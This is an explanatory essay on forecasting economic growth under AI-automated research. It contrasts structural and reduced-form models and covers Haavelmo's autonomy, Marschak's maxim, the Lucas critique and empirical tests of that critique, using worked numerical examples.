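# Structural and reduced-form forecasts of AI-driven growth, and the Lucas critique

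## Two ways of forecasting growth and the problem AI poses for them

Governments need forecasts of economic growth, often decades ahead, to plan budgets and pensions. Forecasters broadly either fit a curve to past data and extend it, or write equations for the processes that generate growth and solve them for future years. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that a relationship fitted to past data can fail when the conditions that produced the data change, which economists now call the Lucas critique. Artificial intelligence may bring such a change, because it could take over research, which many growth economists regard as the main source of rising living standards.

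### One question, two procedures

Suppose we want to forecast US growth in the 2030s. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Real GDP leaves out changes in prices, so it rises only when output does. The growth rate is the percentage change from one year to the next. US GDP per person has grown at a remarkably steady rate of roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, according to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026).

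Growth compounds because each year's 2 percent applies to a base that includes the growth of earlier years. At 2 percent, income per person doubles in about 35 years and rises nearly twentyfold in 150. Constant growth appears as a straight line when the logarithm of income per person is plotted against the year, and a forecaster can predict the 2030s by extending that line. Ten more years at 2 percent multiply income by 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22. This fitted trend depends only on time and has no terms for workers, machines or laboratories.

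Total GDP growth is about equal to growth in income per person plus population growth. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that makes projections for the US Congress, expects population growth to average 0.3 percent a year over the next decade, as Fortune (2026) reports. Extending the trend in income per person therefore gives GDP growth of about 2.3 percent a year.

The alternative begins with a production function, a formula for the output that given inputs can produce. A common one is

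Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software) and L is labour. A is total factor productivity, or TFP: output per unit of combined labour and capital, the usual measure of technology. The exponent α is a parameter, a number that stays fixed while the variables move. Economists often set it near one third. In growth rates the formula becomes a sum:

growth of Y = growth of A + α × growth of K + (1 − α) × growth of L

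If TFP grows by 1 percent a year, capital by 2 percent and labour by 0.3 percent, output grows by about 1.9 percent.

CBO (2025) uses a model of this type, based on labour, capital and TFP, to make long-range projections of potential GDP, the most the economy could sustainably produce. In CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), potential GDP grows by 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036. With population growth of 0.3 percent, that is about 1.5 percent per person, half a percentage point below the historical trend. Part of the gap comes from ageing. CBO expects the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.5 percent in 2025 to 61.9 percent in 2036. A forecaster who models labour separately can account for this decline, while one who extends a line through past incomes has to adjust the line by hand.

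CBO's baseline assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth from 2026 to 2036, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*. That adds up to the 1 percent of extra output in 2036 that Fortune reports. But a production function alone does not explain why the boost should be 0.1 points rather than 1 or 10. In the simplest growth models, which build on the work of Robert Solow, TFP growth comes from outside the model. CBO's projection therefore combines equations for how labour and capital produce output with an outside estimate of how technology improves.

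To explain TFP, the forecaster also needs an equation for research. Axios' *How economic growth can endure as population growth slows* (2021) sums up the mechanism in Jones's work as growth coming from ideas and ideas coming from people. The flow of new ideas depends on research effort (how much work goes into finding them) and on how hard the remaining ideas are to find. The forecaster starts with this year's research effort, works out the new ideas it yields, raises TFP accordingly, computes next year's output, and repeats. The calculation then produces the growth rate for the 2030s. A structural model is made up of equations like these, each meant to describe one mechanism and to keep holding when other parts of the economy change.

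Much in such a model turns on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input or task can replace another when their relative costs change. Suppose output depends equally on two tasks, in quantities X₁ and X₂, and the elasticity is σ:

Y = [½ X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ X₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose there is one unit of each task, and a machine then multiplies the quantity of the first by a hundred while the second stays the same. If σ is 2, output rises about thirtyfold. If σ is 1, the formula becomes √(X₁X₂) and output rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, output almost doubles, and further improvement in the automated task cannot raise it past double.

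Jones calls the tasks that hold back output "weak links". He observes that a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide which calculation to run. The growth model in *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) therefore uses an elasticity below 1.

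Economists can't observe an elasticity directly, so they often calibrate it by choosing a value that makes the model reproduce selected facts, usually from the past. Jones and Tonetti use several decades of data on earlier automation. A structural forecast therefore also relies on past data, but uses it to set the model's parameters, while a fitted trend uses it to set the growth rate itself. The case for preferring the structural forecast depends on whether its parameters are more stable than the growth rate.

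### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Forecasts of AI and growth can also be unconditional or conditional. An unconditional forecast states what will happen, all things considered, such as growth of 2.5 percent. A conditional forecast states what will happen if a premise holds, such as growth of 10 percent if AI does most research. Slow growth in the 2030s would count against the unconditional forecast only if it were below 2.5 percent, and against the conditional forecast only if AI had done most of the research.

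A structural model's forecasts are usually conditional, because someone has to assume a path for AI before the equations can be solved. Yale economists recently used survey respondents' expectations for AI to derive a scenario in which productivity grows 2.5 percent a year for five years, then put it into a small model of the economy. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) notes that the results are not the economists' own predictions. Jones and Tonetti's paper likewise gives different results under different assumptions about AI. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites a result in which output is only 4 percent higher by 2040, while Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) cites the fastest scenario, in which growth reaches 13 percent a year by then.

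An unconditional growth forecast is the average of the conditional forecasts for each scenario, weighted by the probability of each scenario. Someone who expects little growth from AI may therefore believe that powerful AI is unlikely or that it would not raise growth much, and we can't tell which from the unconditional forecast alone.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey issued as a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper in May 2026, separates the two. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered five groups: 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the general public. Respondents forecast annual growth in US real GDP from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030 and from 2045 to 2050, first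 unconditionally and then under three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030.

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can write a literature review at the level of a good doctoral student. In the moderate scenario, it is an effective collaborator, and largely autonomous laboratories make rapid but incremental advances. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers compress years of work into months or even days. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how quickly firms would use those capabilities.

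The median unconditional forecast was 2.5 percent a year. That is above the typical baselines from government agencies and private forecasters, which Karger and colleagues put at 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. But it is close to recent GDP growth, which was about 2.4 percent a year from 2020 to 2024. The medians are higher under the rapid scenario, as shown in the table, which combines the industry and policy groups as "AI experts."

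| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | Unconditional, 2025–29 | Rapid AI progress, 2025–29 | Rapid AI progress, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

For all respondents together, the median forecast under rapid progress is 4 percent growth in the late 2040s. The survey did not ask directly about the 2030s, but Karger and colleagues interpolate linearly between the economists' forecasts for the two periods, which gives annual growth for the decade of 2.5 percent unconditionally and about 3.4 percent under rapid progress. GDP doubles in 28 years at 2.5 percent and in 20 years at 3.5 percent. This difference compounds into a large gap in output by 2050, when the economy reaches $54.7 trillion on the economists' rapid path, against $43.7 trillion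 on their unconditional path.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6 percent, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14.0 percent. Their median growth forecasts to 2030 were 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 percent respectively. Weighting these forecasts by the probabilities gives 2.5 percent, the same as their unconditional median, although averages and medians need not combine this way. If the probability of rapid progress rose from 14 to 50 percent and the other two shrank in proportion, the weighted forecast would rise only to about 2.8 percent. If rapid progress were certain, the forecast would be 3.3 percent.

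The economists' forecasts stay near the trend, then, mainly because of what they think powerful AI would do to the economy, and much less because of how likely they think it is. Karger and colleagues also find that differing views about the economic effects of highly capable AI account for more of the economists' disagreement than differing views about the pace of AI progress. Individual economists were also unsure of their own forecasts. Under rapid progress, their median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts for growth in the late 2040s were 1 and 7 percent, respectively.

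Respondents gave these conditional forecasts as numbers with written explanations, and did not have to use a model. Many of them appealed to history. Economists cited past growth rates and the decades that passed before electrification, cars and personal computers showed up in productivity. Of all the groups, superforecasters relied most heavily on past growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the organisation that ran the survey with its academic partners, adds that some economists doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, arguing that none ever has.

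That record is strong evidence about an economy in which people do the research. The rapid scenario describes a different economy that itself has no precedent, so the lack of a precedent for its growth is weaker evidence against it. The adoption lags are better evidence because there is a mechanism behind them. Firms need time to reorganise, and power plants take years to build. Forecasters still have to consider whether AI would shorten those delays too.

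### When machines do the research

All the data behind the 2 percent trend come from an economy in which people came up with the ideas. Their tools improved, but the number of researchers depended on the size of the population and how many people chose the work. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes how research effort would grow with computing power instead of population if AI systems could read the literature, form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results. The same article finds published forecasts of AI's contribution over the next decade that range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year.

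A forecaster cannot enter such a change into a fitted trend. The 2 percent figure summarises the combined past effects of population, education, investment and research, and it does not show how much faster or slower growth would be if one of them behaved differently. Defenders of the trend can answer that it has already continued through the introduction of electricity and the computer.

A structural model can represent the change directly because research effort is one of its variables. A forecaster can raise it tenfold and solve the model again. But the result is only as reliable as the equation that turns effort into ideas, which economists have estimated using data on human researchers. They have likewise inferred the elasticity of substitution between tasks from machines that could do only some of those tasks. Jones thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed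 up growth, but he expects weak links to delay most of the gain until machines can do nearly everything.

Structural and reduced-form forecasts both depend, in different ways, on data from an economy in which people did the research. If machines do the research instead, a structural model has an advantage only if its equations still hold after the change, and an equation is not guaranteed to hold just because it models research.

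## What makes an economic relationship structural

Economists call an equation autonomous if it keeps holding when other parts of the economy change. The term comes from the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, who used it in a memorandum for a 1938 conference in Cambridge. Trygve Haavelmo, who had worked as Frisch's assistant, credits him in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944) and explains the idea with a car.

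### The car and the throttle

Suppose a driver takes a car onto a flat, dry road and records the top speed it reaches at each throttle position. The records give an accurate relation between throttle and speed, which the driver can use to hold the car at any chosen speed. But the relation depends on every working part staying the same. If a mechanic changes the gearbox, the same throttle position gives a different speed, and the driver can't work out the new speed from the old records. The laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold in the altered car.

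Those laws are harder to use, though, because an engineer who predicts the car's speed from them has to measure each part and calculate how the parts act together. A driver who only wants to hold a steady speed in an unaltered car is better off with the throttle records.

Haavelmo also defines degrees of autonomy. He starts with the collection Ω of all structures the economy might plausibly have, where a structure is a complete set of equations. A relation A holds in only some of these structures, which form a smaller collection ω_A. The larger ω_A is compared with Ω, the more autonomous A is.

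A relation's past record does not measure its autonomy, because the record depends on which changes happened to occur. If no one ever alters the car, the throttle relation will look as permanent as the laws of friction. Haavelmo therefore distinguishes a factor's potential influence, which is how much the outcome would change if the factor did, from its factual influence, which is how much it contributed to the variation in a given set of data. A factor that has hardly varied has almost no factual influence, however large its potential influence, so economists who fit equations to the data tend to drop it. Haavelmo thought that they often discarded the parts of a theory that would have explained a later break in the data. Research done by machines is such a factor, since it is almost absent from past growth data.

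### Solving a system of equations

The same difficulty arises whenever several equations hold at once, as in this invented example of a wheat market. Buyers want more wheat when their income, Y, is higher and less when the price, P, is higher. Farmers supply more when the price is higher and less when the cost of fertiliser, C, is higher. Q is the quantity of wheat.

Demand: Q = 100 + Y − 3P

Supply: Q = 2P − C

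The model has to explain the price and the quantity, while income and fertiliser cost come from outside it. The price settles where buyers want exactly what farmers supply, so 100 + Y − 3P = 2P − C. Collecting the price terms gives 5P = 100 + Y + C, and therefore

P = 20 + 0.2Y + 0.2C

Putting this price into the supply equation gives

Q = 40 + 0.4Y − 0.6C

These last two equations are the reduced form, which relates each outcome to the outside factors alone. If income is 50 and fertiliser cost is 10, the price is 32 and the quantity is 54. As long as the demand and supply equations stay the same, the reduced form predicts as well as they do. A forecaster could estimate it directly from past records, without knowing how buyers or farmers behave.

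Now suppose farmers get machines that let them expand the harvest much more when the price rises, so supply becomes Q = 7P − C. Buyers behave as before.

| | Before the machines | After the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Q = 100 + Y − 3P | Q = 100 + Y − 3P |
| Supply | Q = 2P − C | Q = 7P − C |
| Solved for price | P = 20 + 0.2Y + 0.2C | P = 10 + 0.1Y + 0.1C |
| Solved for quantity | Q = 40 + 0.4Y − 0.6C | Q = 70 + 0.7Y − 0.3C |
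| Price when Y = 50, C = 10 | 32 | 16 |
| Quantity when Y = 50, C = 10 | 54 | 102 |

Every number in the reduced form has changed. Even the effect of income on price has halved, although income enters only the demand equation. A forecaster who kept the old reduced form would still predict a price of 32 and a quantity of 54. The demand equation is still correct, and at the new price of 16 it gives a quantity of 102. But to find that price, the forecaster also needs the new supply equation, and can't get it from wheat prices recorded before the machines arrived.

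A fitted trend is even more fragile than the reduced form. Suppose that, before farmers get the machines, income rises by 5 every year while fertiliser cost stays at 10. The price then rises by 1 a year and the quantity by 2, and a forecaster could extend both trends without measuring income. If income growth stops, the trends fail but the reduced form still holds. If farmers get the machines, both fail and only the demand equation holds.

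Haavelmo calls a relation confluent if it comes from combining other relations, and argues that it usually has less autonomy than those relations, and never more. The 2 percent trend in US income per person is highly confluent because it combines so many influences. It has persisted through changes in some of them, which can happen when changes in different parts of an economy offset one another. But a forecaster who relies on this needs a reason to think the next changes will also offset one another.

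### Structural with respect to which changes?

Haavelmo treats a relation as autonomous only with respect to some class of changes. For example, the relationship between the price of wheat and the quantity demanded may still hold after farmers adopt new machinery, but not after a cheap substitute for bread arrives.

Under Leonid Hurwicz's 1962 definition, as Heckman (2010) explains it in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, a relationship is structural if it stays the same under a class of policy interventions. It then gives valid forecasts for policies in that class. *Econometric Causality* (Heckman, 2023) adds that the class need not include all interventions, and that the definition does not depend on any particular form of equation or method of estimation. An equation can therefore be structural for a tax but not for a new technology,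 so describing it as structural is incomplete unless the change is also specified.

Haavelmo later used the word even more broadly. In *Structural Models and Econometrics*, written in 1954 but long unpublished, Haavelmo (2015) calls an economic relation structural if it holds under specified conditions that someone could in principle reproduce in an experiment. By that standard, even the throttle relation is structural for an unaltered car on a flat, dry road.

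Haavelmo also cautions that any relation that looks basic may follow from a more basic one. The demand for wheat, for example, depends on household budgets and tastes, and tastes depend on upbringing and advertising. Modeling these deeper causes may give equations that survive more changes, but there is no obvious place to stop. Rust warns in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, a review of a book by the economist Kenneth Wolpin, that there may be no truly structural parameters, meaning ones that no policy affects. Even if he is right, an equation can be structural under Hurwicz's definition, which requires only that it survive the change the forecaster has in mind.

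Economists also cannot recognise an autonomous equation by its form. Haavelmo shows this with a model in which banks can lend more than people save, and the excess is proportional to the gap between the interest rate banks charge and the rate that would make lending equal saving. If this relationship follows from how savers and borrowers respond to interest rates, it holds whatever rate the banks choose. But if the excess and the gap have each grown linearly for some unrelated reason, an economist could fit an equation of the same form that would break down if the banks changed their policy. Economists need to know something about banks and borrowers beyond the data they are fitting to tell the two cases apart, which is why Haavelmo calls constructing autonomous systems an art.

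The economist Tjalling Koopmans had a more practical version of the idea, according to a conference discussion in *Semaine d'étude sur le role de l'analyse econometrique*: a relation is autonomous if a modeller can move it from one model to another. Growth economists attempt something like this when they use an equation estimated on human researchers in a model where machines do the research.

### How much structure a question needs

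Forecasters often don't need a full structural model. Jacob Marschak argued in 1953 that they need only enough structure to account for the relationships that the change being considered would alter, a principle that Heckman named Marschak's Maxim.

Marschak's example was a monopolist, the only seller of a good, who faces a tax on each unit sold. To put numbers on it, suppose the monopolist can sell q units at a price of 20 − q each, that a unit costs 4 to make, and that the tax is 2. Profit is then

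(20 − q − 4 − 2) × q = 14q − q²

which peaks at 49 when the monopolist sells 7 units. A monopolist who has tried different outputs can find the peak by plotting past profits against output. While the tax stays at 2, this fitted curve is enough, and there is no need to know the demand curve.

If the tax rises to 6, the old profit curve still peaks at 7 units, but producing 7 would now earn only 21. The best output is 5 units, which earns 25. The monopolist can find this by subtracting the additional tax of 4q from the old curve, which gives 10q − q². Because demand and production cost have not changed, the monopolist still doesn't need to estimate them separately.

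A government that sets the tax needs to know how output responds to it. If the tax has varied, the government can estimate the response directly from past tax rates and output, and will find that q = 8 − 0.5 × tax. If there has never been a tax, it has to derive the response from demand, production cost and the assumption that the monopolist maximises profit.

Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, compares forecasting a familiar policy to looking up an answer in a table, and credits Marschak with the case for using structural equations when the policy is new. Suppose the government introduces a tax of 5 per unit in the wheat market, before farmers have their machines. Buyers pay 5 more than farmers receive, so the demand equation becomes Q = 100 + Y − 3(P + 5), where P is what farmers receive. With income at 50 and fertiliser cost at 10, the forecaster can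 calculate, without data from any earlier wheat tax, that farmers receive 29, buyers pay 34 and the quantity falls from 54 to 48.

The calculation works because buyers respond to a tax of 5 as they would to a price increase of 5, and they have faced price changes before. Heckman stresses that knowing the structural parameters is not enough without a link of this kind between the new policy and something that varied in the past. If a government began setting taxes at random in an economy where there had never been uncertainty, past data would contain no such link, and no econometric model could forecast the effect. Marschak also assumed that demand and supply were straight lines, which allowed him to extend them to prices outside the range seen in the past.

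Past data can still help when they come from different conditions. Haavelmo's 1954 paper gives the example of a government that plans to fix the price of a good and wants to know how much people will buy. Data from an ordinary market can answer this if the same parameter governs buyers' response in both settings and the economist allows for the differences between them. For automated research, the equivalent assumption is that the same parameters govern how many ideas come from work by machines and work by people.

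### Causal, mechanistic and choice-based equations

The reduced form of the wheat market is causal, although economists often treat "structural" as a synonym for "causal". For example, a rise of 10 in fertiliser cost causes the price to rise by 2. Heckman points out that structural and reduced-form equations can both describe causal effects, but they hold different things constant. An extra unit of income raises the demand for wheat by 1 if the price is held constant, but raises the quantity by only 0.4 once the price adjusts. Both effects are real, but the second changes when farmers get new machines. A well-run experiment can therefore measure a causal effect correctly and still give a poor forecast for a different economy.

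A mechanistic equation describes how a process works, but it can be accurate without being autonomous, meaning that it continues to hold when other parts of the system change. An accurate description of every valve in a petrol engine would be useless once someone replaced the engine with an electric motor. The laws of thermodynamics would still hold, although physicists established them before they agreed that atoms exist. Knowing the mechanism does help a forecaster judge whether an equation will still hold after a particular change, which is a good reason to prefer mechanistic equations.

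Since the 1970s many economists have reserved "structural" for models derived from the choices of households and firms. They hope that the preference and technology parameters in these models, often called deep parameters, will stay fixed when policy changes. Robert Lucas's critique, from the same period, encouraged this hope. But deriving an equation from choices does not guarantee that its parameters will stay fixed, because tastes and technology can change. An equation can also be structural in Hurwicz's sense without such a derivation. Heckman notes that both "structural" and "reduced form" have drifted far from their original meanings, and that economists now use "reduced form" in several conflicting ways. Some mean a simple approximation to an economic model, and others mean an estimate from an experiment with no explicit model.

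### Three hard cases

A production function seems a good candidate for a structural equation, because it describes what inputs can produce rather than what people decide to do. Haavelmo classes production functions as technical relations, separate from relations that describe behaviour. If α, the exponent on capital, is one third, doubling the capital stock raises output by 26 percent. This should hold whether the new capital comes from a tax cut, foreign investment or higher saving, so the function is structural for those changes. It may not be structural for an invention that lets machines do work only people could do before. If the invention raised α to one half, the same doubling would raise output by 41 percent. A national production function also combines thousands of firms, so α can change when some industries grow and others shrink, even if no firm changes its methods.

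Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It is a fitted trend with time as its only variable. The trend has little autonomy because it depends on chip makers' research budgets, the demand for chips and the physics of very small circuits, yet it lasted for decades. By Marschak's maxim, forecasters can extend the trend if they expect none of these conditions to change, but they cannot use it to predict the effect of halving research budgets. Growth modellers sometimes take the future path of computing power from a trend like this one. If the trend breaks, their forecasts will fail even if the other equations still hold.

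Adoption curves are harder to classify. The share of firms that use a new technology often follows an S-shape, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A common formula for the share s is

growth of s per year = r × s × (1 − s)

where r sets the speed. If r is 0.44, the share takes about five years to go from 10 to 50 percent and another five to reach 90 percent. The formula looks like a description of contagion, in which firms that lack the technology learn about it from firms that have it. But the same curve can arise without any contagion. Firms may differ in how much the technology is worth to them and adopt it when its price falls far enough, and a steady fall in price can then produce exactly the same S-shape.

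The two explanations imply different forecasts if the price suddenly drops. Suppose 10 percent of firms have adopted the technology, and the S-curve puts the share at 50 percent in five years. The price then falls overnight by as much as it would normally fall over those five years. If price was holding firms back, the share jumps to 50 percent almost at once. If firms are waiting to learn from one another, and the price cut does not speed up their learning, the share still takes five years to reach 50 percent. Both explanations fit the S-curve equally well, so a forecaster needs other evidence to choose between them, such as how firms responded to sudden price cuts in the past.

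## The Lucas critique and the evidence for it

By the early 1970s, economists had fitted large sets of equations for consumption, investment, wages and prices. They used these models to forecast the next few quarters and to advise governments on new policies. In his 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas accepted that the models forecast well but argued that they could not show what a new policy would do. He reasoned that people act on their expectations about policy, so the equations were not, in Haavelmo's terms, autonomous with respect to changes in policy.

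### From expectations to coefficients

A fitted equation for national consumption sums up how much millions of households decide to spend, and one for investment sums up the decisions of firms. The coefficients therefore reflect people's decision rules, which depend on what people expect. For example, a household spends more of an extra $1,000 if it expects the same sum every year than if it expects the payment only once. When people learn of a change in policy, they change their expectations, and so their decision rules. The coefficients estimated under the old policy then no longer describe what people do.

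Economists usually treated the coefficients, which Lucas calls θ, as constants. He replaces them with a function, θ(policy), which gives a different set of coefficients for each policy rule. To compare two rules, economists have to know this function. If their data come from a period with only one rule, they cannot estimate it without a theory of how people form expectations.

Lucas's first example is consumption. Milton Friedman had proposed that households spend a fixed share of their permanent income, roughly the steady income they expect over the long run. John Muth had worked out how a household should estimate that income when some changes in its income last and others don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a household spends 90 percent of its permanent income and has learned that about 30 percent of any surprise in its income will last. When its income unexpectedly rises by $1,000,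 it raises its estimate of permanent income by $300 and its spending by $270. If the extra income continues, the household raises its estimate each year, and its spending reaches $459 above the old level in the second year and $591 in the third. An equation fitted to this household's past income and spending will predict its spending well.

Now suppose the government announces a permanent payment of $1,000 a year. The household knows the money will last, so it immediately spends an extra $900. The fitted equation still predicts $270. This error shrinks over the years, but Lucas shows that if the payment grows at a constant rate, the percentage error need not disappear. A policy of random payments and charges would change the 30 percent itself, because each surprise in income would be less likely to last.

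These results require people to understand the new policy, which Lucas does not assume they always do immediately. He argues that economists can predict people's responses only when economists and the public have the same view of what the policy is. If a government acts unpredictably or misleads people, the fitted equation may fail, and economists won't know which expectations to put into a structural model. The critique therefore favours structural models only for policies that people understand. Lucas concluded that governments have to explain a policy to the public if they want to know its effects in advance.

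Lucas called the argument a syllogism, and its conclusion does follow from its premises. But it establishes only that the coefficients will change, not by how much. If the household had learned that 95 percent of income surprises last, the fitted equation would have predicted extra spending of $855 instead of $900, a difference few forecasters would have minded.

### Good forecasts from unstable equations

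Lucas considered the models' short-run forecasts a remarkable success, and he attributed it to how forecasters used the models. They often re-estimated their equations. They rarely used data from before 1947, although more data would have helped if the coefficients had been constant. When a model had predicted too much for several quarters in a row, they lowered its next prediction by the average error. These practices can keep forecasts close to actual outcomes while the coefficients drift.

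Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had proposed a model of such drift, in which each coefficient moves by a random amount every period. Suppose a coefficient typically moves by 0.01 in a quarter. Because random moves partly cancel, it will typically be about 0.02 from its starting point after a year and 0.1 after 25 years. The uncertainty grows without limit with the horizon, so a model that forecasts the next quarter accurately may still be wrong about a policy's effects over decades. For the same reason, a good record over one or two years is weak evidence for a growth forecast to 2050.

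Lucas attributed part of the drift to people adapting to new conditions, and accepted that new technology could also cause some of it. He also warned that coefficients sometimes jump, which makes even short-run forecasts fail. For example, if a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, households that believe it will end mostly pay it out of savings. The share of after-tax income they spend rises at once, so an equation that treats this share as constant overestimates the fall in spending.

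### A tax credit that firms expect to end

Lucas used the investment tax credit to estimate how large the errors can be. The credit lets a firm deduct part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how firms' demand for equipment responds to its cost and used the estimates to calculate the effects of tax changes. Lucas considered their work the best of its kind, but they had implicitly assumed that every tax change was permanent. Governments that use the credit to fight recessions, however, want firms to see it as temporary, so that they buy equipment now instead of later.

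Suppose a machine costs 100 and the credit is 10 percent. Lucas used Hall and Jorgenson's annual rates of 14 percent for the cost of capital and 15 percent for depreciation. He also assumed that firms can trade used machines freely, so their price follows the price of new ones net of the credit. Without a credit, owning the machine for a year costs 14 in financing and 15 in depreciation, or 29 in total.

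If the credit is permanent, the firm pays 90 for the machine, or 102.6 by the end of the year including the cost of finance. The remaining 85 percent of the machine is then worth 76.5, because a new one still costs 90. Owning the machine for the year therefore costs 26.1, which is 2.9 less than without the credit.

If the credit lasts only this year, the firm still pays 90 for a machine. Because a new machine will cost 100 next year, the used one will then be worth 85, and the cost of using it for the year falls to 17.6. A firm that has no credit now but expects one next year has reason to wait. If it buys now at 100, its machine will lose value when the credit arrives, and using it for the year will cost 37.5.

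In Lucas's model, the amount of equipment that firms want rises in proportion to the fall in this yearly cost. The table applies his formula to three patterns.

| Pattern of the credit | Yearly cost without the credit | Yearly cost with the credit | Fall in cost | Effect relative to a permanent credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced once, then permanent | 29.0 | 26.1 | 2.9 | 1 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | 30.7 | 17.6 | 13.1 | 4.5 |
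| On roughly every other year | 37.5 | 17.6 | 19.9 | 6.9 |

The ratios are the same for a credit of any size. Lucas rounds the largest ratio to about 7 and treats 4.5 as more realistic. In the 4.5 case, a firm without a credit has a one-in-five chance of getting one next year, so it expects a new machine to cost 98 on average. All three rows use the same demand for equipment, cost of finance and depreciation, and differ only in what firms expect. Hall and Jorgenson's method gives the effect in the top row regardless of which pattern the government follows.

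The larger ratios compare years with and without the credit once firms are used to the pattern. They overstate what a government would gain by introducing the policy, because firms postpone some purchases in years without a credit, when the yearly cost is 30.7 instead of 29. Lucas also assumed that firms reach their desired stock of equipment within a year, and thought more realistic delays would probably make the 4.5 somewhat smaller.

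These are calculations from a model, not measurements of investment. Lucas doubted that economists could accurately assess the actual 1962 credit, because it was new and they would have to infer what firms expected of it. His method works best for a policy with an established pattern.

### Inflation and output

The example that most influenced policy was the Phillips curve, the historical tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. The large models of the time implied that a government could permanently raise output by accepting permanently higher inflation.

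In Lucas's alternative, sellers see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When their price rises, they can't tell whether demand for their product has grown or all prices have gone up, so they assume some of each and produce a little more. Output therefore rises above its trend only when inflation is higher than people expected:

output above trend = a × (inflation − expected inflation)

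Suppose a is 0.5 and people expect inflation of 2 percent. In a year when inflation happens to be 4 percent, output is 1 percent above trend. Data from many such years show a stable relationship between inflation and output. But if the government aims for 4 percent every year, people come to expect it and output returns to trend. Policy can also lower a by making the general price level more erratic, because sellers then attribute more of any price rise to inflation and increase output less in response.

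### Tests on past changes of policy

Lucas's examples assume a particular way of forming expectations, so economists need data to find out whether coefficients move in practice when policy changes. The first large survey of the evidence, *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (Ericsson and Irons, 1995), gave the critique little support. Ericsson and Irons examined every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence for the critique. They also reported that numerous studies had refuted it for particular relationships, and used the demand for money in the United Kingdom as an example.

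Researchers have used a test for super exogeneity, which means that an equation for people's behaviour stays the same when policymakers change how they set policy. They estimate one equation for the policy variable and another for how people respond to it, then check each for a break. If the policy equation breaks and the behavioural one does not, the critique does not seem to apply to that behaviour. If neither breaks, the test is inconclusive because the data contain no detectable change in how policy is set.

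A test like this is informative only if it would detect an equation that no longer holds. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) tried it on a simulated economy in which the critique was true by construction. In an earlier version of the study, he used monetary policy rules estimated from the periods when Arthur Burns, Paul Volcker and Alan Greenspan chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Each simulated history switched from one rule to another halfway through.

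With 100 years of data and a switch from Burns's rule to Volcker's, the test often detected the policy change but missed its consequences. Among the histories where it detected the change, it wrongly found the money demand equation stable in 40 percent and the consumption equation stable in 94 percent. With 200 years of data, the figures were 9 and 83 percent. The test did much better on a switch from Burns's rule to Greenspan's, where it missed the break in 0.1 and 9 percent of the 100-year histories. But most economic series are shorter than 100 years, so the results that Ericsson and Irons collected are weaker evidence against the critique than they seemed.

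### Small changes or weak tests

Several economists had found that the Federal Reserve changed its behaviour around 1980. John Taylor, for example, estimated that it raised interest rates by about 0.8 percentage points for each point of inflation in 1960–79, and by about 1.5 points in 1987–97. Yet simple equations that predict output and inflation from their own past values often appeared stable across the change. *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch, 2002) considered another explanation for this, that the coefficients had moved but only slightly.

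Rudebusch simulated economies in which people look ahead, with 120 quarters under an early policy rule and 120 under a later one. He used three estimated pairs of rules and varied the influence of expectations from modest to implausibly strong, simulating 5,000 histories for each combination. He then fitted the simple equations to each history and applied a Chow test, which checks whether separate coefficients for the two halves fit the data significantly better than one set for the whole period. He set the test's false-positive rate at 5 percent. Across the combinations, the test detected the real break in a median of 6 percent of histories and a maximum of 15.8 percent.

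The test may have been weak, so Rudebusch also compared the average coefficients under the different rules and found that they barely differed. The sum of the coefficients on past inflation, which measures how long a burst of inflation lasts, varied by at most 0.18 across the rules in any one version of the economy. This is better evidence of stability than a test that fails to detect a change, because averaging over thousands of histories removes most of the noise. But the results depend on the model. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the effect of interest rates on output, from 0.09 to 0.2, the highest detection rate rose to 45 percent.

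Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, argue that the coefficients did change substantially and that the Chow test failed to detect this. The test assumes that an equation's random errors are equally large before and after the break. In their simulated economy, the policy change also reduces volatility, so the typical error in the inflation equation falls from 1.55 to 0.65. They corrected for this by rescaling each period's data by the size of its errors.

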